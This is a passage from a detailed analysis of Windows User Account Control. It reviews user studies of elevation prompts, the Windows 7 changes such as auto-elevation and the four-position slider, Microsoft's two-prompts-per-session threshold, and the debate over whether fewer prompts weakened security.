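The approval rate for the unrelated prompt was therefore 61 percent. With 36 people, the margin of error runs from about 45 to 75 percent, but even 75 percent is well below the roughly 90 percent in Microsoft's data. If people had clicked Continue regardless of what was on the screen, the two rates should have been similar. A third of the participants refused the request, so the prompts did give some protection.

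Even so, people approved the unrelated request more often than not. Malware can also try again after a refusal. If a user had a 61 percent chance of approving each prompt, regardless of earlier answers, at least one of three attempts would succeed 94 percent of the time. In practice, some people would become suspicious after the first prompt, and others would give in to make the prompts stop.

Motiee's thesis, *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* (2011), reports that 69 percent of participants either did not use UAC or responded to it incorrectly. This matches the 22 people who approved the unrelated prompt plus the nine who had disabled UAC, 31 of the 45 in total. On those 31 laptops, a program could have obtained administrator rights without giving the owner a good reason.

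Participants who understood what the prompts were for were more likely to respond correctly. Many lacked the background to do so. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91 percent did not know the benefits of working without administrator rights or the risks of having them. They mostly knew what standard accounts would not let them do. However, people who know more about computers may also be more attentive when using them, so this link does not prove that explaining the prompts better would have changed people's answers.

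In most comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between Vista and Windows 7 users. Windows 7 showed fewer prompts, but the sample was too small to tell whether people judge prompts better when they see fewer. If the 36 people with UAC switched on were split between the two versions in the same proportion as the whole sample, 24 had Vista and 12 had Windows 7. A study of this size would miss a true difference of 30 percentage points in approval rates about half the time. Windows 7 had also been on sale for less than a year when the study appeared, so its users may still have had habits from earlier versions.

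The laboratory setting is another reason to treat the results with caution. *The challenges of understanding users’ security-related knowledge, behaviour, and motivations*, which discusses the study's methods, lists the difficulty of getting people to behave realistically and of generalising the results to a wider community. Participants may have approved prompts more readily because they assumed a university would not let anything harm their computers. They may also have been more careful than usual because someone was observing them. They had something to lose because they used their own laptops, but it is hard to know how much that offset the effects of the setting.

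The study also did not vary the number of prompts, so it could not show whether participants would have responded better if they had seen fewer beforehand.

### A larger test at home

Christin, Egelman and colleagues tested a real UAC prompt on many more people in *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011). They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them to download an unknown program and run it on their own computers for an hour. The job description called the program a "Distributed Computing Client" but did not explain what it did. The program collected some anonymous information about the computer and ran a timer. The payment rose from one cent to a dollar over five weeks.

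Each person who downloaded the program had a 50 percent chance of getting a version that requested administrator rights. On Vista and Windows 7, this version triggered a UAC prompt, while the other started without one. Because the assignment was random, any clear difference in how many people went on to run the program would have been an effect of the prompt.

People downloaded the program 1,714 times, and at least 965 ran it. The researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. A request for full control of the computer did not noticeably discourage participants, even though they knew almost nothing about the program.

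The prompt may still have had some effect. The experiment also accepted people with Windows XP, which had no UAC, and the researchers did not check who had disabled the feature. These people could not see a prompt, so including them would have made any effect look smaller. With about 860 downloads of each version, a difference of less than about 5 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. If only half of the people who got the version requesting administrator rights could see the prompt, it could have put off almost 10 percent of those who saw it without producing a significant difference.

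Christin and colleagues argued that people who had disabled UAC did not distort the result, because disabling it was part of how people really used the feature. That is reasonable for measuring how much UAC protected Windows users as a whole, but only people who saw a prompt can show whether people read them.

The size of the payment made a clearer difference. When it was one cent, 22 percent of the people who viewed the job ran the program, compared with 43 percent when it was a dollar. About 70 percent of those who answered a survey afterwards understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous. Those paid 50 cents or more rated the danger higher, on average, than those paid less, which suggests that the larger payments attracted people whom the risk would otherwise have put off. At least 17 participants ran the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer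 separate from the real one, although some may have done so only because they normally used a Mac or Linux.

Many of these people may have read the prompt, understood the danger and decided the payment was worth it. Others had found reassurance elsewhere. On forums where Mechanical Turk workers compared jobs, users rated this one as legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software had given no warning. Neither fact showed that the program was safe, but both were easier to judge than the UAC prompt.

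A later experiment tested whether people could recognise a false prompt. In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (2012), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues found that 57 of the 192 people assigned an imitation UAC window entered what they later admitted was their real password.

### Trust, misunderstanding and habit

People may approve a harmful request because they misunderstand it, because they click out of habit, or because they trust it when it fits something they have just started. The approval looks the same in each case. Clearer wording should help people who misunderstand the prompts, and fewer prompts should help those who have stopped reading them. Neither helps much when someone reads a prompt, understands it and has good reason to expect it.

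In British Columbia, 94 percent approved the fake prompt that appeared during an installation, compared with 61 percent for the unrelated one. Trust best explains the difference, since largely the same people saw both prompts and brought the same habits and knowledge to each. Someone who has just started an installer has already decided to install the program and expects Windows to ask for permission, and the request usually does come from the installer.

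Even a careful user might approve a prompt in that situation, because reading it closely would not reveal that malware had replaced Setup.exe, as in Russinovich's example. An attacker who waits for an installation can therefore exploit a decision the user made for good reasons.

Microsoft's laboratory figures and the link between understanding and correct responses in British Columbia directly support the explanation that people misunderstood the prompts. Motiee later studied what information a prompt should contain by testing thirteen possible items with 48 people. Participants found the program's name, origin, description and digital certificate, the changes it would make, and the result of an antivirus scan the most understandable and useful. Vista's dialog already showed some of these, but not the changes a program would make. The study was mainly about what people understood and preferred,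 and a prompt that people prefer may not lead them to better decisions.

In *Intention Based Authorization Dialog Boxes*, Santa (2012) suggested replacing the approval question with a list of things the user might be trying to do, such as installing a program or changing a setting. The user picks one, and the system lets the program continue only if the choice matches what the program has requested. Users do not have to judge a technical warning, and they cannot get used to clicking in the same place because the order of the list changes every time.

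In a survey of 93 people, both experienced and inexperienced users preferred Santa's dialogs to ordinary yes-or-no ones. The design could help with misunderstanding and habit. Misplaced trust would be harder to prevent, because a person who wanted to install a game would choose the option to install a program and so approve a malicious file that had replaced the game's installer.

The evidence for habituation comes mostly from other kinds of dialog. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that used brain imaging to measure how people responded to repeated warnings. The response weakened by the second showing and kept falling steadily with each repetition. It fell more for security warnings than for general software dialogs. People's attention recovered after some time without the warnings.

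This suggests that people can start to habituate well before they have seen hundreds of prompts, and that a break can partly undo the effect. But a weaker brain response does not always mean a worse decision. Recognising a familiar dialog takes less effort, and someone who knows its layout may still read the one line that changes, such as the program's name.

*Trained to accept?* reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. They accepted more readily when it looked more like a software licence agreement, which people routinely agree to without reading. Polite wording and buttons that made it clear the decision was voluntary led fewer people to accept, which suggests that at least some would refuse when they noticed they had a choice.

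If people carry the habit of approving without reading from licence agreements to other dialogs, some Vista users may have had it before they saw their first UAC prompt. Internet Explorer's warnings and other programs' dialogs would have kept the habit going. In that case, reducing the number of UAC prompts would restore less of people's attention than the experiments with repeated warnings suggest.

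Habituation may also explain some of the 22 approvals of the unrelated prompt in British Columbia, but the study did not separate it from misunderstanding, which may explain them too. A direct test would randomly assign people to answer a few or many genuine prompts, then show everyone the same fake one. If habituation were an important cause, people who had answered many prompts would approve the fake one more often. None of these UAC experiments made that comparison, so they cannot show how much more carefully people would have read the prompts if they had appeared less often.

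## What did Windows 7 change?

Windows 7, released in October 2009, showed fewer elevation prompts than Vista. Microsoft redesigned some tasks so that they no longer needed administrator rights, and it merged some series of prompts into one. By default, Windows 7 also gave many of its own programs administrator rights without a prompt. Of the three changes, only this one removed a check. Microsoft expected users to see 29 percent fewer prompts. A reviewer tested 17 kinds of task that triggered prompts in Vista and found that about two thirds no longer did.

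A year earlier, Fathi had said that Microsoft wanted to cut unnecessary and duplicate prompts so that people could more easily spot the critical ones, to make the remaining prompts more informative, and to give people more obvious control over when prompts appeared.

### Tasks that no longer needed administrator rights

In its design guide for Windows 7, Microsoft told developers to make each feature work for standard users wherever possible, so that no prompt would be needed. Its example was the time zone, which Vista had let all users change, although changing the clock still required administrator rights. The button for changing the clock has a small shield, which Windows uses to mark commands that require elevation, and the time zone button has none.

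Windows 7 treated more tasks this way. According to Russinovich, standard users could now refresh the computer's network address, change the size of text and images, view the firewall settings, and install optional updates and drivers from Windows Update. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* also lists pairing Bluetooth devices and resetting the network adapter.

Some of these changes let anyone view settings, such as those for the firewall, that still required administrator rights to change. Others limited what the user could choose. A malicious driver could take over a computer, but a standard user could install only drivers that came with Windows or from Windows Update, so malware acting in the user's name could install only those drivers too.

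These prompts disappeared for everyone, including standard users, who would otherwise have needed someone with an administrator's password. The user's programs did not gain administrator rights. Malware could perform the same tasks without a prompt, but it could not use those tasks to change the rest of the system.

### One prompt in place of several

In the original version of Vista, creating a folder inside Program Files brought up four prompts. Service Pack 1 reduced them to one. Computerworld's *Changes to UAC in Vista SP1* gave the change little credit, because people rarely create folders there. Windows 7 merged more of the prompts for file operations. It also merged the prompts that Internet Explorer users saw when they ran an installer or added an ActiveX control, a small program that extends the browser.

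The design guide turned this into a general rule that one task should need only one elevation. A program that had received administrator rights should keep them for as long as the task needed them and then give them up. If a task might not need the rights, the program should wait as long as possible before requesting them. If the program also showed its own confirmation, the elevation prompt should come afterward. A person who changed their mind before that point would then never see the prompt.

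Downloads needed a different solution because the two dialogs came from different parts of Windows. Lawrence (2015) explained in *Security UI* that Windows checks whether the downloaded program will need elevation and, if so, suppresses the older warning and shows only the elevation prompt.

Lawrence, a former Microsoft program manager, pointed out that a developer could get a friendlier dialog by requesting more rights, even though Microsoft wanted UAC to encourage developers to request fewer. A downloaded program that runs with standard rights still brings up the older warning, which looks complicated and frightening. A program that requests control of the whole computer gets the elevation prompt, which looks simpler and more trustworthy.

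Merging prompts saves clicks, and the user can still refuse the whole task. It would not have lowered Microsoft's figure for the share of sessions with a prompt, because a session with merged prompts still has one, and the figure never counted the older download warning as a prompt.

### Clearer dialogs

Microsoft also rewrote the dialogs, which did not affect how many appeared. Vista's headings were vague. Microsoft's *What do the colors in the elevation dialog mean?* lists "A program needs your permission to continue" for signed programs and "An unidentified program wants access to your computer" for unsigned ones. The buttons also varied between dialogs. According to Microsoft's *User Interface*, a note for developers, Windows 7 made the answers a plain Yes or No and clearly showed the program's name, publisher and where the file came from.

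Showing the file's origin was particularly useful for downloads, because Windows now suppressed its warning about running programs from the internet. In Microsoft's lab, far more people could explain why one of the new designs had appeared than could explain why a Vista dialog had.

The colours became simpler too. Microsoft's *UAC Processes and Interactions* describes a blue background for both Windows components and trusted, signed programs from other publishers, with a slightly different shield for each. Unsigned programs had a yellow background. Distinguishing Windows components from other signed programs mattered less than before, because most Windows components no longer triggered a prompt by default.

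The new dialog also linked to the UAC settings, which Fathi had admitted were hard to find in Vista. People annoyed by a prompt could now use the link to change how often prompts appeared.

### Four settings instead of two

Windows 7 replaced Vista's on/off setting for UAC with a four-position slider. Microsoft's blog post *User Account Control (UAC)*, published before the test version came out, described the slider in detail.

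| Setting | Prompts when other companies' programs request administrator rights | Prompts when the user changes Windows settings | Uses the secure desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify only when programs try to make changes (default) | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| The same, without dimming the desktop | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| Never notify | No | No | No prompts |

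The top position reproduced Vista's normal behaviour. The bottom one turned off the prompts, but it also gave full rights to every program an administrator started and stopped Windows from redirecting older programs' files to private folders. It also disabled Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, a feature that limited the harm malware could do after infecting the browser.

The setting that left the desktop undimmed showed as many prompts as the default but made them less disruptive. Microsoft offered it partly because some video drivers were slow to switch to the secure desktop. *Windows 7 Feature Focus* (Thurrott, 2010) noted that people could keep working while the prompt waited but could also lose it among their other windows. Malware could also disguise the prompt more easily without the secure desktop.

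Thurrott suggested naming the slider's four positions "really annoying", "annoying", "less annoying" and "Windows XP". He had been a fierce critic of UAC, but now wrote that it was not really that annoying and advised readers to leave the slider alone.

Most people probably did so without his advice, since most Vista users had kept UAC on. The default therefore mattered more than the range of settings. Microsoft chose the second position with home computer owners in mind, most of whom used a single administrator account. It wanted them to concentrate on requests from outside programs. DeVaan reported an experiment with early users that supported the choice.

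Prompts about outside programs may have been the most useful ones. In *What triggers User Account Control prompts?*, Bott (2007) described at least two times when a Vista prompt made him stop and wonder whether he trusted a program. He looked it up, found bad reviews and did not install it. Someone who has just opened the firewall settings to change them has much less to find out. However, Bott was a Windows expert, and less experienced users may not have known where to look.

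People who upgraded from Vista did not keep their old UAC setting, so anyone who had turned it off presumably found it on again, at the new, quieter default. Current versions of Windows still have the slider and the same default.

The two new settings applied only to Protected Administrators. Standard users benefited from the redesigned tasks, but they still had to enter an administrator's password to change a protected Windows setting. The new default made administrator accounts more convenient, though Microsoft still recommended standard accounts as safer.

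### How auto-elevation works

Under the default setting, a Protected Administrator who opens Task Manager, the tool for viewing and stopping running programs, sees no prompt. Windows gives Task Manager the full administrator token, as Vista did after the user clicked Continue. Microsoft calls this auto-elevation. According to Russinovich, an ordinary program must meet three conditions:

1. It has the digital signature that Microsoft uses for code included with Windows. Microsoft's signature on its other products is not enough.
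2. It is in a protected folder, which standard users cannot modify. These include System32, most of its subfolders, and a few folders inside Program Files, such as the one for Windows Defender.
3. Its manifest marks it as eligible, or its name is on a fixed list inside Windows. The list is for programs that Microsoft also distributes for older versions of Windows, where the mark in the manifest would cause an error.

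The signature shows that nobody has altered the program since Microsoft signed it. The folder rule blocks the trick of copying a genuine program to another folder and putting malicious libraries beside it.

Some of Windows's own programs still prompted because they had neither the mark nor a place on the list. Microsoft's *Windows 7 and UAC* gives the registry editor as an example, whereas the Microsoft Management Console did not prompt.

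The console needed an additional rule because it loads administrative tools named in a separate file, so checking only the console would not show what it was about to run. Windows therefore requires that the file also have the Windows signature, be in a protected folder and appear on an internal list. That list includes nearly all such files that come with Windows.

The UAC team had considered this same console too dangerous to exempt in 2006. The rule about the file prevented malware from loading its own tools, but not from opening an approved one. To operate that tool, malware would still have to get around another Windows protection, which stops programs with standard rights from sending clicks or keystrokes to elevated ones.

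Auto-elevation also covers some components that other programs call to do part of their work. Both the component and the calling program must be part of Windows. Explorer uses such a component to copy, move, rename or delete files in protected locations, so a Protected Administrator can create a folder inside Program Files without seeing a prompt.

That one task took four prompts in the original Vista, one in Service Pack 1 and none in Windows 7. Service Pack 1 merged the prompts but still let the user refuse. Windows 7 used auto-elevation, so the task still required administrator rights but Windows granted them without a prompt. Changing the time zone, by contrast, stopped triggering a prompt because it no longer required those rights.

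After testers objected that a program could silently turn the prompts off, Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced an exception to the new default that would require approval for any change to the UAC setting. The wider argument continued over whether auto-elevation weakened security.

### What Microsoft refused to exempt

Microsoft chose which programs to auto-elevate mainly with software developers in mind. Russinovich wrote that the test was whether a developer could come to depend on administrator rights through auto-elevation, by accident or with trivial effort.

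The command prompt failed this test. It is a window for typing text commands, but another program can also start it with a script, a prepared list of commands. If Windows had elevated it automatically, a developer could have used it to run any task that required administrator rights, and users would have seen no prompt to complain about. Leaving it out didn't affect most people, since they didn't need a command prompt with administrator rights.

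Microsoft excluded Rundll32, a program that runs code from libraries, for a similar reason. Windows used it to open some Control Panel pages, but developers could also use it to load any other library. A developer who did this could have made a program that required administrator rights without realising it.

Users had been asking since Vista's test versions to add their own programs to the list, usually because a non-Microsoft program they used every day brought up a prompt every time. Russinovich acknowledged their frustration and conceded that some of these programs might legitimately need administrator rights, but Windows 7 did not let users add them.

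The UAC team had refused in 2006 because malware could misuse an exempt program. Russinovich's reason was that developers would stop fixing their software. Letting only administrators change the list would not have helped, because most installers already run with administrator rights, and a developer could have written one that added the program to the list. The user would have approved one prompt during installation, and the program would then have started with full rights every time without another prompt.

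Microsoft had evidence that pressure on developers worked, though its figures had the weaknesses already described. In August 2010, its security specialist Crispin Cowan estimated that the number of programs requiring administrator rights had fallen from about 900,000 to 180,000, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft*. But this pressure could not help people using programs that were no longer maintained, who had to keep answering the prompt, turn UAC off or replace the program.

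The policy also treated Microsoft more leniently than other companies. Russinovich argued that prompts did nothing to encourage Microsoft to improve Windows, and only forced people to click through a dialog that the vast majority did not read. Yet Fathi had credited UAC with greatly reducing the number of Windows components with full access to the system. Auto-elevation let a Windows component keep its administrator rights without annoying anyone, while an outside program with the same needs still triggered a prompt.

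In a discussion of browser security, Cowan gave a more general reason for removing prompts: "Prompts in which the answer is almost always 'yes' are evil." That would justify removing many prompts about Windows settings, but also the prompt for a trusted accounting program that its owner opened every morning.

Microsoft later dropped auto-elevation for users of Administrator protection, the stricter mode available in Windows 11. This mode requires the user to authorise every administrative operation, including those by Windows' own programs. Microsoft has warned developers that users may therefore see more elevation prompts.

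### How large was the reduction?

Microsoft's overview of the changes compares Vista Service Pack 1 with Windows 7 at its new default level and at a level that also prompts for changes to Windows settings. Auto-elevation does not operate at the second level, so any reduction in prompts there must have come from other changes, such as redesigned tasks and merged prompts.

| Task | Always notify | Default setting |
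|---|---|---|
| Using Windows Update | No prompts | No prompts |
| Setting up and troubleshooting a network | Fewer | No prompts |
| Changing personalization settings | Fewer | No prompts |
| Installing ActiveX controls | Fewer | Fewer |
| Setting up backups | Same number | No prompts |
| Using Windows Easy Transfer, which moves files to a new computer | Same number | Fewer |

Auto-elevation therefore accounts for all of the improvement in setting up backups and none of the improvement in Windows Update. For networks and personalization, it removed the prompts that remained after the other changes. The comparison is only a rough guide because it gives no numbers. It also lists no prompts for installing software at the default setting, which contradicts Russinovich's account of that setting.

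Paul Cooke, a Microsoft director responsible for business security in Windows 7, said in April 2009 that Microsoft expected "a 29% decrease in UAC prompts compared to Windows Vista", according to Computerworld. The forecast was based on Microsoft's test version and internal testing. He said Microsoft had reduced prompting at 16 different points. The 29% figure refers to the total number of prompts people would see, which is closer to their everyday experience than a count of tasks, but it was a forecast made before the final version existed.

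Windows itself had caused about 40 percent of prompts in Vista, and Cooke said that its components would no longer cause any. If everything else had stayed the same, the total should have fallen by about 40 percent, which is more than it did. The registry editor and a few other Windows programs still prompted, which would explain part of the difference.

The testers may explain more of it. People who try unfinished versions of Windows probably install a lot of other software, and the new default still prompted for installations. Windows itself would then have caused a smaller share of their prompts, leaving less for Microsoft to remove. Cooke expected the reduction to grow once less experienced people bought computers with Windows 7 already installed.

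Digital Citizen's *Windows 7 vs. Windows Vista* reported a much larger reduction. Its reviewer adapted Bott's list of actions that triggered prompts in Vista into 17 kinds of task, including installing programs, changing firewall settings, adding user accounts and defragmenting a disk. The reviewer tried each on both systems at their default settings. All 17 triggered prompts in Vista, compared with 5.5 in Windows 7, a reduction of about 68 percent.

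The half point was for uninstalling programs. In Windows 7, removing Microsoft's Silverlight browser plug-in brought up a prompt, but removing the other programs in the test did not.

Vista got a perfect score largely because the reviewer's task list began as a list of things that made Vista prompt. For example, Task Scheduler prompted in Vista when the reviewer opened it from the Control Panel but not from the Start menu, so the reviewer used the Control Panel for the test.

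The test also weighted every kind of task equally, so changing the type of a user account, which a person might do once a year, counted as much as daily use of an older program that needed administrator rights. Many of the 17 tasks used Windows' own tools, which benefited most from auto-elevation.

Both figures could be right for the same person. Suppose a Vista user answers 20 prompts in a month. Fourteen come from two kinds of task, installing programs and running an old program as an administrator, and six come from four kinds of change to Windows settings. If Windows 7 removes only the settings prompts, the kinds of task that cause a prompt fall from six to two, or 67 percent, but total prompts fall from 20 to 14, or 30 percent.

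## Where does the limit of two prompts per session come from?

The limit comes from an experiment Microsoft ran on an early version of Windows 7 while choosing the new default. People who saw more than two elevation prompts in a session found them irritating, and the new default made such sessions much rarer. Microsoft did not publish how many prompts it took before people stopped reading them.

### The experiment

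DeVaan described the experiment in February 2009, in a reply to critics of the new default. He was the senior vice president in charge of the core of Windows, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Plans To Fix UAC Security in Windows 7 RC* (2009). The participants were "two groups of regular people" who used Milestone 3 (M3), a version from before the public beta. Microsoft gave half of them the "Always notify" setting and the other half the new default, which left out most prompts about Windows' own settings.

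A session lasted from turning the computer on to turning it off, or one day if that was shorter. Participants who saw more than two prompts in a session felt that the prompts were irritating and interfered with their use of the computer. In the "Always notify" group, 15 percent of sessions had more than two prompts, compared with 4 percent in the group with the new default.

The "Always notify" group saw slightly fewer prompts than they would have seen in Vista. M3 was build 6801, according to Microsoft's *First Look at Windows 7*, and Microsoft had already told users of that build that they were seeing fewer prompts and redesigned dialogs. Both groups had these improvements, so the comparison shows only the effect of the new setting. In Vista, the same people would probably have gone over the threshold more often.

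DeVaan did not report how many people took part, how Microsoft recruited them or how long the experiment lasted. It may have been short. Microsoft gave M3 to people at a developers' conference in late October 2008 (Microsoft, 2008) and used the experiment's results to choose the default for the beta, which came out in January. If the participants received M3 at about the same time as the developers, Microsoft had little more than two months of data when it chose the default.

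He gave no confidence intervals either, but the difference in prompts is probably real, since the new default was designed to show fewer of them. If each group had only 100 sessions, about 15 would have gone over the threshold in one and 4 in the other, which is unlikely to happen by chance if the sessions are independent. The exact ratio would be much less certain. Sessions from the same person tend to resemble each other, so 100 sessions from five people would be weaker evidence than 100 from 100 people.

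### What the threshold measures

DeVaan did not explain how Microsoft measured irritation. The company might have asked people to rate the prompts after each session, or interviewed them at the end of the study and compared their answers with the number of prompts they had seen. People remember annoying days better than quiet ones, so the two methods could give different thresholds.

It is also unclear whether irritation jumped at the third prompt or rose steadily from the first and passed some level that Microsoft had chosen. If it rose steadily, a limit of one or three might have worked almost as well. The third prompt may not have been the only cause of the irritation either. People often see many prompts in a session when they are setting up a computer or trying to fix a fault, and they might have been irritable even with fewer prompts.

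Press reports described the limit as two prompts a day instead of two per session. One example is HITB's *Microsoft cites 'click fatigue' for Windows 7 security change* (2009), which reproduced the opening of a news story. A daily limit is stricter for anyone who turns the computer off between tasks. A person who turns a computer on three times a day could see six prompts without having more than two in any session.

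The phrase "click fatigue" in that headline also blurs a more important distinction, between being tired of the prompts and no longer paying attention to them. DeVaan's threshold concerns only tiredness. He made a separate claim about attention, that the benefit of the information in the dialog "decreases substantially as the number of notifications increases". He based it on usage data, surveys, field tests and laboratory tests, and concluded that Windows should show people only key information, to avoid a reflex to answer yes. But he did not say how quickly the benefit fell, or whether it depended on the number of prompts in a session or the total a person had ever seen.

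People may get annoyed by prompts and stop paying attention to them at different points. Reading a prompt takes more effort than clicking through it, so the most careful users may be the first to get irritated, while someone who approves everything by reflex may hardly notice a fourth prompt. In the brain-imaging experiment on repeated warnings, people's response had already weakened by the second showing, which suggests that attention can start to fall before a person reaches DeVaan's threshold.

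How much a limit of two would improve people's decisions depends on when they stop reading prompts. Suppose a session that used to have five prompts now has two. If people read the first two prompts in every session and click through the rest, the share they read rises from 40 to 100 percent. If they gave up reading prompts during their first month with Vista, the share stays close to zero. They would be less irritated in both cases.

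Microsoft could have tested this by showing both groups the same fake prompt near the end, or by comparing how often each group approved requests from outside programs, which triggered prompts under both settings. Approval rates are weaker evidence, but Microsoft already collected them. DeVaan reported neither comparison.

Windows 7 never enforced the limit, and one session in 24 still had more than two prompts under the new default. Microsoft used the threshold to compare two settings. The threshold counted every prompt equally, so it could not show which ones were worth keeping. A reader commenting on DeVaan's post pointed out that requiring approval for changes to the UAC setting itself, the exception that Microsoft soon announced, would hardly affect the number of sessions over the limit, because people rarely change that setting.

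### The malware comparison

DeVaan also compared how many people in each group had malware reach their computers. He counted the cases in which Windows Defender, Windows' built-in anti-malware program, had cleaned something, and found "no meaningful difference". Without the number of infections, it is hard to tell whether the two settings were equally safe or the experiment was too small to show a difference.

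Other Microsoft data give a rough idea of how many infections to expect. Microsoft reported that its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which removes common malware, had cleaned 20.5 million computers in two years and had run 1.9 billion times in the first half of 2007. If each computer ran the tool once a month, about 320 million computers were using it, and the tool cleaned roughly 3 in every 1,000 each month.

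At that rate, a group of 1,000 people would have had five or six infections in two months. Microsoft would have needed more than 4,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a doubling. Defender looked for a different range of unwanted software, so the true rate could have been higher or lower. Still, an experiment large enough to show a difference in prompts, which are common, can easily be much too small to show a difference in infections.

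Defender may also have missed most of the malware. A reader of DeVaan's post tested Defender on 2,236 malware samples from his own collection, all more than a year old. It detected 95, about 4 percent, while a scanner from the antivirus company Kaspersky detected 2,216. One person's collection may not resemble the malware that reaches ordinary users, but DeVaan accepted the criticism. He confirmed that the experiment had used only Defender and promised better measures for a larger study during the beta.

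If Defender missed the same share of infections in both groups, the comparison would still be fair but would include fewer infections. The problem would be more serious if malware could turn Defender off after gaining administrator rights, because those infections would go uncounted. If they were more common under one setting, that setting would look safer than it was.

Even a much larger experiment with a better scanner would not have settled the main dispute. DeVaan himself distinguished between malware getting onto a computer and what it could do once it was running. He measured how often the first happened, while the critics argued that the new default made it easier for malware already on the computer to gain more rights. Both settings still showed a prompt when an outside installer requested administrator rights, so there was little reason to expect a difference in what he measured.

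Much malware also ran without triggering a prompt. Infopackets' *Win7 User Account Control (UAC) Ineffective* describes a test in which Chester Wisniewski of Sophos tried ten malicious programs on Windows 7. Two did not work, and only one of the other eight triggered a prompt. The test was tiny, and Sophos sells antivirus software, but if most malware behaved this way, even users who read every prompt would have had few chances to block it.

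The malware result is therefore weak support for the new default. If the groups were reasonably large, it is evidence against a very large increase in ordinary infections. It gives almost no information about malware written to exploit the new setting, since attackers had barely had time to study it.

### How many prompts did people see?

DeVaan gave the share of sessions with more than two prompts but not the average number of prompts per session. A simple model gives an estimate. It assumes that prompts arrive independently, so that seeing one makes another neither more nor less likely. The number of prompts in a session then follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events. If λ is the average number of prompts per session, then:

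share of sessions with more than two prompts = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The three terms in the last bracket account for sessions with no prompts, one prompt and two prompts. In the table below, Microsoft reported the figures marked with an asterisk, and the rest are calculations from the model.

| | Average prompts per session | Sessions with any prompt | Sessions with more than two |
|---|---|---|---|
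| M3, "Always notify" | 1.33 | 74% | 15%* |
| M3, new default | 0.76 | 53% | 4%* |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | 0.40 | 33%* | 0.8% |

In this model, the new default reduced the average number of prompts by 43 percent and the number of sessions over the limit by 72 percent. The second reduction is larger because a session needs at least three prompts to go over the limit, and each prompt has become less likely. If the model were right, a fairly modest cut in prompts could make irritating sessions much rarer.

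The Vista figures are a reason to doubt the model. Vista showed at least one prompt in 33 percent of sessions, and from that the model predicts that only about one session in 125 would have more than two. Sessions with more than two prompts were nearly 19 times as common as that in the "Always notify" group, although M3 required approval for fewer tasks than Vista did.

Part of the gap may arise because M3 users had newly installed systems, on which prompts are more frequent. Microsoft's introduction to M3, for example, describes choosing a clean installation and then spending about ten minutes installing device drivers. But even for Vista's first several months, when half of sessions had a prompt, only one session in 30 would exceed the limit under the model.

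Fathi and DeVaan also defined a session differently. Fathi's sessions ended when the user logged off, while DeVaan's ended when the computer powered down. If two family members used a computer one after the other without turning it off, Fathi would have counted two sessions and DeVaan one. Even if every one of DeVaan's sessions contained two of Fathi's, the model would give about one session in 21 over the limit, starting from the Service Pack 1 figure. That is still far fewer than one in 6.7.

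Together, the two explanations close the gap. If M3 users saw prompts as often as Vista's first users, and each of their sessions was twice as long as Fathi's, the model predicts that 16 percent of sessions would exceed the limit. But the assumption about length is extreme, because most home computers had only one account, and an owner who turns the computer off at the end produces one session under either definition.

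More likely, prompts came in bursts. Someone setting up a computer may install several programs in an hour and then none for weeks. A single task could also cause several prompts, as creating a folder inside Program Files did in the original Vista. Many sessions could therefore go over the limit even though most had no prompts.

Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported Microsoft's later forecast of 29 percent fewer prompts than Vista, which fits this explanation only loosely. The forecast reduction should have been larger than the model's 43 percent, because it included improvements that both M3 groups already had. If prompts were independent, cutting an average of 1.33 per session by 29 percent would still leave one session in 14 over the limit, compared with the one in 24 that DeVaan reported. The forecast came from different users and a later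 version, so the mismatch is only a hint that the model's estimate of how many prompts the new default removed is too high.

When prompts come in bursts, the effect of a reduction depends on which prompts are removed. Suppose that, out of 100 sessions, 20 have one prompt, 15 have four, and the rest have none, for a total of 80 prompts. Removing all 20 single prompts cuts the total by 25 percent, but the 15 irritating sessions still have four prompts each. Merging each burst of four into two prompts cuts the total by 38 percent and brings every session within the limit.

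## Did asking less make Windows less safe?

Asking less made Windows somewhat less safe. Windows 7 lost little or no protection by letting standard users do more or by merging repeated prompts. But auto-elevation let malware that was already running gain administrator rights without a prompt, and attackers later exploited this. There are no good figures for how many more computers this harmed. Microsoft now offers a stricter mode in Windows 11 that prompts for nearly every elevation, but it is off by default.

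### A setting that other software could change

The dispute began with the Windows 7 beta of January 2009. Under its new default, users could change Windows' own settings, including the UAC slider, without an approval prompt. A program with standard rights could therefore operate the slider as if it were the user and turn off all later prompts. The blogger Long Zheng published a demonstration at the end of the month.

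Microsoft first replied that this was not a vulnerability. DeVaan argued that the critics had shown only what malware could do once it was running, and that nobody had reported a way for it to get onto a computer without the user's consent. Internet Explorer prompted users before running a downloaded program and could warn them about malicious sites, and modern email programs blocked dangerous attachments.

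He also thought the prompts did little against malware already running, because clever malware would avoid anything that needed elevation. UAC helped most by prompting before software was installed, and the new default still did that. People who wanted more protection could choose "Always notify" or use a standard account, and the criticism didn't apply to either.

Readers of his post were not persuaded. One wrote that he did not need to know when his son's friend took a drink from the fridge, but would very much want to know if the friend was removing the lock from his bedroom door. Another pointed out that malware can come bundled with a program the user wants, so the user could let it in believing the program was legitimate. A third objected that a program needed approval to get administrator rights once, but could turn off the approval requirement altogether without asking.

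One reader defended Microsoft, arguing that most installers request administrator rights anyway. A malicious installer that the user had approved would therefore already control the computer and would not need to change the slider. The reader asked for a case in which the extra prompt would make a real difference.

A person who runs a small downloaded tool or script that never requests elevation has agreed to let it run with standard rights, and the filtered token is supposed to limit it to those rights. In the beta, such a program could turn off the prompts that enforced this limit.

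DeVaan's reliance on consent conflicted with his own warning that frequent prompts lead people to answer yes by reflex. People could also approve Internet Explorer's download warning by reflex, so it was a weak reason to omit a later check.

### The reversal

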